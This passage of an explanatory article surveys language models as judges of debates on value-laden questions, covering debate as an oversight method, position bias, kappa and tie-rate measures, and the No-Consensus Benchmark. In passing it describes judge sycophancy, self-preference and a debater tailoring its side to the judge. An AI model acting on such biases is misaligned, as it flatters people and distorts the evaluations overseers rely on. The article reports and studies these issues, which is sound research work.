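# Language models as judges of debates on subjective and value-laden questions

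## How a model judges a debate, and how to test it without an answer key

A model judge is a language model that reads a set of arguments, or an account of a quarrel, and picks a winner, gives a score or assigns blame. Many of the questions people now put to these judges are value-laden, meaning that the answer depends on moral, political or personal values and there is no agreed answer key. Examples include whether a city should ban private cars from its centre and whether a guest was wrong to leave a wedding early. Researchers want to know whether a judge's verdict on such a question depends on the arguments or on something else, such as which side spoke first, but they cannot test this by marking verdicts right or wrong.

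### Debate as a method of oversight

The idea of having AI systems argue in front of a judge comes from AI safety research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The paper suggested telling the judge to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing".

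The proposal assumes that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. If so, a judge who knows less than the debaters can still reach the right answer. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know any of this beforehand and only has to weigh each point once a debater raises it.

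A preference for warm weather is a harmless value, but Irving and colleagues expected serious values to cause more trouble. They wrote that one could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, since people may not let go of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and asked for experiments on moral questions with judges known to be biased.

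Another difficulty is that a dispute about values may not come down to a fact the judge can look up. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described debaters narrowing their dispute step by step until they reach such a fact. But two debaters could agree on everything checkable about the car ban (traffic, air quality, shop takings) and still disagree about whether the city should adopt it.

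In the 2018 proposal, the judge was human. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. Many later experiments instead use an existing language model as the judge. Typically, two copies of a strong model argue opposite sides for a fixed number of rounds, and a weaker model or a person decides. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write without seeing the other's argument for that round, while in a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer the first within the round. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

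Most of this work uses questions with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), for example, judges answered questions about a story they had not read. The most recent large test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), covers little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Each judge answered before and after the debate, to separate the debate's effect from the judge's existing beliefs. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. The model judges had mixed results, with GPT-5.2 rising from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 falling from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. This method can't measure accuracy on the car ban, because that question has no answer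 key.

### Where else models act as judges

Models are mostly used as judges outside debates. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), for example, one model's ratings of candidate answers serve as the reward for training another model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that developers rely heavily on human labels and model ratings in areas such as creative writing, where no program can check the result. They tested debate as a way to produce better labels, but only on code and logic puzzles, and they left open whether the gains would carry over to questions with less clear-cut answers.

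The other big use is automated evaluation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 and other models to decide which of two chatbots had answered better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of evaluating what language models write. A judge with a political lean would distort the ranking when used for evaluation, and would pass its lean on to the next model when used for training.

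### One verdict, step by step

Suppose Speaker A argues for the car ban and Speaker B against it. A program first combines the instructions, the motion and the transcript into a prompt. The instructions give the judge its role and, more importantly, the standard to judge by. A judge asked who argued better can easily answer which side is right instead.

*TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt for comparing two chatbot answers. The judge is told to compare them impartially on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and to ignore their order, their length and the names of the assistants. It then writes a short explanation and ends with a label for A, B or a tie. Khan and colleagues used a similar prompt for debates, but it allows no tie. Their judge considers each debater's strengths and weaknesses in a marked-off passage and must then answer A or B. In both cases, a program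 extracts the label and records it as the verdict.

Prompts usually ask for the reasoning before the label because a model writes in order, and an explanation written after the label can't affect it. Even when the reasoning comes first, the label doesn't have to follow from it. In one of Soumik's set-ups, the model scored each response from 1 to 5 on five criteria and then gave its verdict in a separate field. Only the verdict counted, so the model could score A higher and still choose B. Researchers can also skip the written label and read the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word. This distinguishes a judge that gives A a probability of 55% from one that gives it 99%.

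All of this is pairwise judging, where the judge sees both sides together. In pointwise judging, it scores one speech at a time. If it gives Speaker A's speech 7 out of 10 and, in a separate call, gives Speaker B's speech 6, the program declares A the winner. Equal scores make a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows quadratically, so ten speeches need only ten scores but make 45 pairs. They also note that separate scores can miss a small difference between two speeches and may shift if the judge model changes. Pointwise judging removes the order of the speeches as a source of error, but a rebuttal is hard to score without seeing what it rebuts.

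### Stability under changes that should not matter

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. To make their answer key reliable, Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. That filter would remove nearly every value-laden question worth asking. For these questions, researchers instead check whether a verdict stays the same after changes that should not affect it, whether it agrees with people's verdicts, whether the judge ever declares a tie, and whether its verdicts are distributed across the options as human answers are.

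The case for testing stability goes back to Irving's Future of Life Institute interview. He imagined two résumés identical except for the name at the top, one sounding white and the other black. Even if we have no idea whether the candidate deserves the job, we can be confident that the name shouldn't decide it. If a debater can use the name to swing the judge, the debate has failed. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) applies the same logic to model judges. It makes an edit to a pair of answers that should not affect the outcome, such as adding a fake citation to the weaker answer, and checks whether the verdict changes. The share of verdicts that change is the flip rate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds a test of consistency across a whole set of verdicts. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is inconsistent, even if it gives the same verdict on each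 pair every time.

Researchers call it a bias when irrelevant features consistently push verdicts in one direction, and four biases come up often. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour an argument because of its place in the order. *Verbosity bias* is a tendency to favour the longer argument whatever its content. *Self-preference*, which Zheng and colleagues call self-enhancement bias, is a tendency to favour text written by the judge itself or by a model of the same family. *Sycophancy* is a tendency to shift a verdict or stance towards an opinion that a user or another party has stated, or that the model presumes they hold. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also uses the word for a debater that picks its side to suit a description of the judge.

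Position bias is the easiest to measure. Suppose a judge sees 100 debates, each in both orders. It picks the same side both times in 70 of them, whoever speaks first both times in 22, and whoever speaks second both times in 8. Its consistency is 70% and its flip rate is 30%. Its net position bias is (22 − 8)/100, or 14 percentage points in favour of the first speaker. Soumik's signed score, the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second, gives the same result. Each of the 70 consistent debates adds one win for each position, so first speakers win 70 + 44 = 114 of the 200 verdicts and second speakers win 70 + 16 = 86, a difference of 28/200, or 14 points.

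Both numbers are needed because a judge whose 30 flips split evenly, 15 and 15, would have no net position bias but would be just as inconsistent. Some flips may also be random, and running the same debate twice in the same order gives an estimate of how many.

A common fix, which Zheng and colleagues adopted, is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the speeches swapped, and declare a winner only if the two verdicts match, otherwise calling a tie. This guards against a judge whose verdict depends on the order in which it reads the speeches. Irving and colleagues had already suggested playing each debate twice so that both debaters get to open, which guards against a real advantage of speaking first, such as framing the issue.

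Stability tests cannot detect partisanship. A judge that sides with the political left in every debate, whatever anyone says, would score 100% on consistency and show no position bias. So would a judge that always calls a tie. Zheng and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent, but warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy. Someone also has to decide which changes should not matter. The name on a résumé clearly should not, but it is less clear that a judge should ignore that the author of an argument about a war is fighting in it.

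### Agreement with people

The next option is to compare the judge with human judges of the same material. Raw agreement can mislead here, because two judges who flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that the judges could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

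Suppose two judges agree on 75 of 100 debates and each chooses "pro" half the time. By chance, they would both choose "pro" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of debates and both choose "con" in another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If both judges instead choose "pro" 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 75 matches give a kappa of only about 0.22. Two judges can therefore agree on most debates mainly because they both favour the same side, not because they agree on the merits.

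Allowing ties makes chance agreement less likely, because there are three labels instead of two. Soumik's best configuration, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched human preferences on 71.0% of a sample of chat answers, for a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of about 36%. How a researcher treats ties can affect the agreement rate more than the choice of judge does. On the opening questions of a chat benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time with ties counted and 85% with ties left out. Pairs of humans agreed 63% of the time with ties and 81% without.

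But people are an unreliable standard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that human annotators are inconsistent on complex tasks too, both on single pairs and across whole sets. When Zheng and colleagues showed experts GPT-4's reasoning in cases where they disagreed with it, the experts called the reasoning reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time. On value-laden questions, the result also depends on which people are asked. If a panel leans one way, a judge's high agreement with it only shows that the judge leans the same way.

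### Ties and the spread of human answers

If a question divides people, one might want a judge to decline to name a winner. The neutrality rate is the share of cases in which a judge declares a tie or gives both sides the same score. It cannot be measured with a prompt that allows only A or B. The No-Consensus Benchmark uses divisive questions to see what judges do when they can decline to name a winner.

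A high neutrality rate can be a sign of poor judging. If one speaker argued much better than the other, a tie is the wrong verdict, even on a question that divides the public evenly. Ties can also come from the procedure. The rule that turns mismatched verdicts into ties would give the judge in the worked example at least 30 ties in 100 debates, even if it never declared one. Coarse scoring scales also produce ties, because two speeches of different quality can both get a 7.

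The remaining test checks whether the judge's verdicts split in the same proportions as people's opinions. If 60% of people favour the car ban and 40% oppose it, a judge that always says "pro" agrees with the majority but misses the minority. Researchers can sample many verdicts, or use the probabilities the model assigns to each label, and compare the result with the split among people. A judge at 95% "pro" and 5% "con" is 35 percentage points away from the public. This approach fits *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which defines human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and with differences between groups taken into account.

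A judge can pass this test for bad reasons. If the speaking order is random, a judge that always picks the first speaker will favor each side about half the time, and so match an evenly divided public regardless of the arguments. The result also depends on which population's answers the judge is compared with, and prejudice can be widespread in a population. Opinion polls also measure what people think of the motion, which may not show who argued better. For example, many people who oppose the car ban could watch a debate on it and admit that their side lost.

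## Comparing model scores with human scores of the same speeches

One way to check a model judge against people is to give both the same debates. Online debating sites made this easier because their users had already voted on thousands of debates. In 2024, several groups tested whether models could name the side those voters had picked.

### Predicting the winner

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, compared models' verdicts with audience votes on 1,500 debates from debate.org. In each debate, two users argued over a motion for several rounds, and others voted on who had made the more convincing arguments. GPT-4 picked the same winner as the audience in 86.2% of debates, GPT-3.5 in 82.0% and Llama-2-70B in 65.7%. Two of the researchers also judged 75 debates and matched the audience 77% and 79% of the time, while GPT-4 matched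 it 84% of the time on the same 75. The paper concludes that the models beat humans, but GPT-4 matched the audience in just four more debates than the better of the two researchers.

The score also depends on which debates are in the test. Liu and colleagues kept only debates that one side had won by more than two votes. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used 833 political debates from the same site, including close results and ties. With three possible answers (pro, con or tie), random guessing would score 33.3%. GPT-4 matched the majority 60.5% of the time, and Llama 2 only 24.9%. An individual voter agreed with the other voters 60.7% of the time, so GPT-4 did about as well as a typical voter. The two teams used different versions of GPT-4, but the close debates probably explain more of the gap between 86% and 60%.

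Some of the agreement between the models and the audience may come from a shared tendency to favour the last speaker. Always naming the last speaker as the winner would match about 67.5% of the audience's verdicts, slightly more than Llama-2-70B matched. Both GPT models also leaned towards the last speaker.

In a smaller test, reported in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024), three student volunteers each read 50 debates between two Llama 2 models on open-ended topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. The students agreed with GPT-4's verdict in 43, 41 and 38 of the 50 debates, or 81% overall. It is hard to say whether 81% is high without knowing how often the students agreed with one another.

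### Rating one speech at a time

Naming a winner doesn't show how good either side was, so in *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had models score single speeches. They reused 631 opening speeches from IBM's tests of Project Debater, a system built to debate people. The speeches average about 600 words and cover 76 topics, including whether to raise fuel tax and whether to ban anonymous posts. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches. The rest came from automatic systems, some built on the 2019 language model GPT-2 and others that strung together arguments people had written.

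Fifteen crowd workers had rated each speech without knowing its origin. They marked from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for supporting the topic. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models nearly the same instructions. The newest models were GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all released in April 2025.

The crowd workers often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.24. IBM's team attributed this to the subjectivity of the task rather than to careless rating. They had planted poor speeches to catch inattentive raters, and the remaining raters scored the experts above the automatic systems on average.

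Sternlicht and colleagues first measured agreement with individual raters. They took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person in each pair with a model, and computed a weighted kappa, which can count scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. Several models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed with them more closely than that.

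A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, even if it tracks their shared opinion imperfectly. If each rating is a shared opinion plus personal noise, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.24, a judge that always reported the shared opinion would correlate with each person at √0.24, or about 0.49. A model could score well below 0.49 and still exceed 0.24. The same reasoning applies roughly to kappa, although kappa is not a correlation.

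The second measure compares each model with the average of all 15 ratings, which is much steadier than any single one. If 0.24 is treated as the reliability of one rating, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

(15 × 0.24) / (1 + 14 × 0.24) ≈ 0.83

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau-c, which compares the number of speech pairs that the model and the people put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.66, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini at 0.65 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.64. Newer reasoning models did not do better, with o3 and o4-mini both at 0.53. Size mattered most among the lowest-scoring models. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.38 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.40, while none of the five models with fewer than 7 billion parameters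 scored above 0.1.

Kappa and tau can rank the same models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but a much lower tau (0.40 against 0.59). Tau depends only on how a model ranks the speeches, while kappa also depends on whether it uses the scale as people do.

Strong models tended to rank the speeches much as people did but score them lower. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, as the crowd did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, nearly two points lower than the crowd did. If the pass mark were 3, the average GPT-2 speech would pass on the crowd's scores but fail on Qwen's.

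The model's scores may be more justified than the crowd's here. GPT-2's speech on fuel tax includes the claim that the people in power now are "very very different from the people who are in power right now". A low score for that looks reasonable, and the crowd may have been lenient. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches, and that averaging the ratings of 15 people smooths out extremes. Averaging narrows the spread between individual speeches, but it cannot raise the mean of a whole group by two points.

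Combining judges did not bring their scores closer to human scores either. An ensemble of the 15 strongest models scored 0.66, the same as GPT-4.1 alone. Averaging helps when judges make different mistakes, so these models probably share many of theirs. On factual questions, Carro and colleagues (2026) likewise found that no way of combining model judges significantly improved accuracy, although weighted voting after a debate raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they agree with people. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports that frontier models often agreed strongly when judging debate replies, partly because some came from the same family, but that their consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

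### Trained adjudicators and close contests

University debating tournaments have trained judges, whereas crowd workers and website users are amateurs. Many of these tournaments use the British Parliamentary format, in which two teams argue each side of the motion and all four compete against one another.

In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested models on 22 such debates from the knockout rounds of major championships. GPT-4 named a winning team 34.9% of the time, and it always chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half. Their Debatrix procedure, in which GPT-3.5 analyses one speech at a time and considers argument, evidence, language and clash separately, was right 51.5% of the time. Both scores are poor. Two teams went through in 16 of the 22 debates, and naming either counted as correct, so a random pick would be right about 43% of the time. Always naming the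 opening opposition team would have been right 73% of the time.

*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses official rankings and speaker scores from 32 tournament debates. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku received the transcripts and the judging manual of the World Universities Debating Championship, under which judges should decide as an ordinary intelligent voter would. When ranking the four teams, all three models were wrong by about one place per team on average, compared with 1.25 places for a random order.

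The models' speaker scores were within five points of the official ones about 70% of the time. A program that ignored the speeches and always answered 80.25, the average official score, would do at least as well. The official scores have a standard deviation of only 2.69 on a scale from 50 to 100, so by Chebyshev's inequality at least 1 − (2.69/5)², or 71%, of them lie within five points of the average, whatever the shape of their distribution.

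These were 2024 models reading transcripts of speeches that the adjudicators had heard, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that agreement depends heavily on how much the speeches differ in quality. The speeches in *Debatable Intelligence* range from muddled GPT-2 output to the work of practised experts, and a judge can get a high tau largely by telling those groups apart. Ranking tournament speakers takes much finer judgement because nearly all of them are good.

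### GPT-4.1 against expert debaters

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two for each topic, to match the number written by human experts. Five of their best judges scored them: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen-2.5-32B, o3-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. All five gave GPT-4.1's speeches a higher average score than the experts' speeches. Either GPT-4.1 wrote better speeches, or the judges give higher scores to the way modern models write.

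Self-preference could explain the verdict of GPT-4.1-mini, which belongs to the same model family as the writer, but not the verdicts of Claude or Llama. The judges also don't favor machine-written text in general, since they gave the older automatic systems very low scores. But GPT-2's speeches are barely coherent, so their low scores don't rule out a preference for polished model prose.

The comparison also favoured GPT-4.1, which wrote its speeches as text with clear paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary. The experts spoke aloud, and the judges read transcripts of the recordings. When Llama-3.3-70B explained its scores, it praised GPT-4.1's speeches for coherence and clarity more than any other speeches. Coherence and clarity are virtues in a speech, but transcription hides them in the experts' work. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that style may account for part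 of the result.

No human rated the GPT-4.1 speeches. The judges' record on the older speeches can't substitute for human ratings, because it doesn't show whether the judges agree with people about which of two good speeches is better.

The closest human evidence comes from *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system, DeepDebater, uses teams of GPT-4.1-mini agents to build arguments from a database of more than three million pieces of evidence used in school and college debates. Five coaches, each with over ten years' experience, rated anonymised arguments from 1 to 5, giving DeepDebater's arguments 4.32 for quality and the human-written ones 3.65. They also scored the system higher on factual accuracy and on how faithfully it summarised its evidence.

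This makes it more plausible that experts would also prefer GPT-4.1's speeches, but it is far from showing that they would. The coaches compared three arguments by DeepDebater with three by people, in a test the researchers ran three times. DeepDebater also searches for evidence and revises its drafts, while GPT-4.1 wrote each speech from a short prompt. In a separate test, DeepDebater won 80% to 85% of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases, but the judges were Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1. A fairer test of the two explanations would have people rate GPT-4.1's speeches blind, alongside speeches that experts had written and edited.

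### What agreement leaves out

Agreement between models and people on factual questions doesn't carry over to questions of value, because some of it comes from both finding the correct answer, and value-laden questions don't have one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models and people gave the same verdict on COVID-19 claims 67.9% of the time after reading a debate, and 52.2% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who had not tailored the case to them. People in that study were right about 70% of the time, as were models without personas. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases even if their mistakes are unrelated.

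The design of *Debatable Intelligence* also limits what its scores can show about fairness. Every speech is an opening speech in support of its motion, so the data includes no rebuttals and cannot show whether a judge would mark down an equally good speech for the other side. Each score combines style, relevance, factual accuracy and strength of argument, so a model and a person can give the same speech a 4 for different reasons.

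And if the crowd itself leans one way, a model that shares its leaning will match its scores better than an even-handed model would.

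## Judges offered a tie on questions that divide people

A judge can agree with people overall but differ from them on the few cases where people disagree with each other. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), two model judges' marks for Thai bar exam essays closely tracked one examiner's marks. That match came from 12 items on which every rater agreed. On the other three, that examiner marked low, two colleagues marked high, and both models gave marks in between.

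*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues at Meta, 2025) presents a test that uses only divisive questions. In conversation, chatbots often respond to these by laying out both sides and declining to choose. The test measures whether the same models stay neutral when they act as judges and can call a tie.

### The No-Consensus Benchmark

Their No-Consensus Benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets, each with two possible answers. The questions cover seven kinds of disagreement.

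| Kind of disagreement | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 143 | Should doctors paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis? |
| Controversial questions | 200 | Should local governments help enforce federal immigration law? |
| Cultural and social norms | 200 | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? |
| Subjective topics | 100 | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? |
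| Causal ambiguity | 78 | Did a father who stopped to help a stranger cause his son's injury in a later car crash? |
| Linguistic inference | 100 | Which of two events better explains how a story got from its first line to its last? |
| Unsolved questions | 84 | Are there parallel universes? |

Four of the datasets record how people answered. For three of them, Radharapu and colleagues kept only questions on which the most common answer got at most 70% of responses. The fourth consists of posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" (AITA), for which they required at least ten votes and used the dataset's default setting of a 50/50 split. For the other datasets, they relied on predicted disagreement, labels from the original sources or their own judgement.

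Not all of these questions are value-laden. Whether there are parallel universes is a question of fact that nobody can answer yet. Another item is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and the researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about whether it belongs in the benchmark. The moral, political, cultural and subjective questions matter most for judging debates about values.

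### Three roles

The team tested five models released in 2023 or 2024: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model played three roles.

As an *answer generator*, the model answered the question itself. The prompt offered a neutral option, such as "both" or "debatable", and the neutrality rate is the share of answers that used it.

As a *judge*, the model read two cases of up to 100 words each, one for each side. Another copy of the model had written them, and a third copy had criticised the drafts so that neither side conceded. A judgment counted as neutral if the judge chose a tie in pairwise judging or gave both sides the same score out of 10 in pointwise judging. The researchers ran each judge three times per question.

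For the *debater* role, two copies of a model argued opposite sides for three rounds. A third copy read the transcript in both orders and declared a winner or a tie, so the neutrality rate for this role also describes a judge's verdicts.

Radharapu and colleagues published GPT-4o's full output on whether people should become vegetarian. When answering the question, the model listed arguments on both sides and called the matter a personal decision. As a pairwise judge, it picked the case for vegetarianism all three times. As a pointwise judge, it scored that case 8, 8 and 8, and the opposing case 7, 7 and 8. After a debate, it again picked the vegetarian side as the winner.

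### Comparing verdicts with a divided public

To compare a judge with people, the researchers turned its verdicts into a distribution. In each round, a side gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its share is the average over the rounds. GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts give the side for vegetarianism a share of 100%. Its pointwise scores give that side two wins and a tie, for a share of (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 83%.

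They then measured the distance between the judge's distribution and the human one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). This compares each distribution with M, the midpoint between them:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖M), multiplies each option's share in P by the logarithm of the ratio of its share in P to its share in M, then adds up the results. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) explains that with base-2 logarithms, JSD runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

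If 60% of people favour vegetarianism and 40% don't, and the judge picks vegetarianism every time, the midpoint between people's split and the judge's is 80% to 20%.

KL(people‖M) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.151

KL(judge‖M) = 1 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322

JSD ≈ (0.151 + 0.322)/2 ≈ 0.24

The same calculation gives about 0.05 for the pointwise judge, at 83% to 17%. A judge that always called a tie would count as 50% to 50% and score about 0.007, almost a perfect match.

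On the moral, causal and linguistic questions, Radharapu and colleagues found that pointwise judges were closer to the human distribution than pairwise judges, and that the most consistent judges were furthest from it. Much of this follows from how Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is calculated. The human majority on these questions is at most 70%, so a judge that names the same winner in every round has a JSD of at least about 0.17, even if it always sides with the majority. Ties move a judge's distribution towards 50/50, whatever the reason for them. A low JSD on these questions therefore doesn't show that a judge has recognised what people disagree about.

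There is also evidence that models fail to reproduce human disagreement when ties play no part. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine model judges with 100 human labels per item on a three-way language task. It measured the difference as total variation distance, the share of votes that would have to move for the two distributions to match. This averaged 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. Nine votes are a small sample, but chance can't account for all of the 0.35, since nine votes drawn at random from an even three-way split would differ from that split by only about 0.18 on average.

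### Neutral answers, decisive verdicts

The table shows each model's neutrality rate in each role, as a simple average of the results for the ten datasets.

| Model | Answering | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61.5% | 6.0% | 61.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 11.4% | 32.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% | 0.3% | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 0.4% | 29.0% | 61.6% |
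| Mistral 7B | 87.8% | 13.1% | 33.0% | 37.6% |

All five models were far less neutral as pairwise judges than when answering questions themselves, and the two Llama models almost never called a tie. Political and social questions showed one of the sharpest contrasts. The models answered 100 such questions from the website ProCon.org neutrally 90% to 99% of the time, but called a tie in 0.3% to 18% of verdicts when judging the same questions pairwise.

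The pointwise results are more mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku looks equally neutral overall in both roles, but on different questions. From answering to judging, its tie rate fell from 90% to 18% on the ProCon questions and rose from 17% to 82% on linguistic inference. GPT-4o and both Llama models also tied more on linguistic inference as pointwise judges than when answering. According to the paper's text, all five models did, but in its own results Mistral 7B fell from 86% to 32%.

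Equal scores are weak evidence of neutrality, because coarse scoring also produces ties. In this experiment, the two sides' scores differed by only 1.13 points on average. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on ordinary prompts and found that their scores bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5, a newer model, scored answers on a wider scale of 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values and gave 67% of pairs equal scores. When it compared the answers side by side and could declare a tie, it almost always picked one. So a judge that scores each side separately may well prefer one even when its scores are equal.

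In some areas, however, models became more neutral after a debate. On linguistic inference, Llama 3.1 8B's neutrality rose from 10% when answering to 59% after a debate, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 8% to 23%. The 8B model also became more neutral on AITA posts (45% to 60%) and national customs (54% to 68%). Radharapu and colleagues suggest that debate may help these models recognise valid competing views in some areas.

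All five models declared ties more often after a debate than as pairwise judges of two short cases, but the prompts also differed. The pairwise prompt asks which assistant answered the question better. The debate prompt asks which answer is "most likely to be correct" and defines a tie as both being equally correct or incorrect. The researchers didn't test the two prompts on the same texts, so the wording could account for much of the difference.

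### How much the prompt contributes

The neutral answers also depended partly on the prompt. When Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the question, with no neutral option, its neutrality rate fell from 73% to 21% on AITA posts and from 84% to 30% on the other moral dilemmas. On the ProCon questions it fell only from 94% to 78%. GPT-4o's neutrality on politics therefore seems fairly robust, while its neutrality on personal conflicts came largely from being offered a neutral option.

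The pairwise judges also had a tie option and rarely used it, but ties can be rare on other questions too. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie in 4.25% of single-question comparisons between chatbots. The No-Consensus Benchmark has no comparison set of questions on which people agree, so it can't show whether judges call ties more or less often when people are divided.

Newer models may be just as decisive. *JudgeProfile* (2026) publishes individual verdicts from judges that could call a tie. In 15 of its cases, seven of the judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-26B, gave 105 verdicts and no ties. They often disagreed about the winner, which shows that models can be decisive even about cases that divide them. These were not the benchmark's questions, so the verdicts are only indirect evidence about it.

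A low neutrality rate also doesn't prove that a judge prefers one stance, because position bias alone could produce it. The researchers reversed the order in half the pairwise cases, which stops position bias from favouring "yes" or "no" overall but doesn't turn the biased verdicts into ties.

Radharapu and colleagues also replaced the written cases with a single word for each side, such as "yes" and "no", and had GPT-4o judge those. On the ProCon questions, its pairwise tie rate rose from 18% to 98%. On linguistic inference, it still picked a winner 93% of the time. The researchers attributed the ties to the poor quality of one-word answers, which GPT-4o also scored very low. But one word was enough to identify each side, so GPT-4o could still have voted for the political side it favoured. That it almost always declared a tie instead suggests its political verdicts depend on having some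 text to assess.

### The same judge with different debaters

If judges respond to the text of a debate, their tie rates should change when a different model writes it. To test this, Radharapu and colleagues had every model judge debates between copies of each of the five models, then compared the tie rates.

| Judge | Tie rate across the five debater models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8–11% |
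| GPT-4o | 33–40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20–27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–65% |
| Mistral 7B | 32–38% |

The tie rate depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely called a tie, whichever models were debating, while Llama 3.1 8B usually did, even when stronger models wrote the arguments.

Tie rates varied more within some datasets than these averages show. On the 43 moral dilemmas with human answers from outside Reddit, GPT-4o's tie rate ranged from 14% with Mistral 7B debating to 49% with Llama 3.1 70B. On national customs, it ranged from 47% to 69%. The set of moral dilemmas is small, but these results don't fit the paper's description of minimal variation in every dataset.

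Radharapu and colleagues go further and conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the arguments. The tie rate can't show that, because it can stay the same even when nearly every verdict reverses. For example, a judge could call 8 ties in 100 debates and find for "yes" in the other 92, then call 8 ties again on the same questions with new debaters but find for "no" in the other 92. Testing for a fixed stance requires checking whether the judge keeps picking the same side of a moral question when the debaters change.

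### When a tie is the wrong verdict

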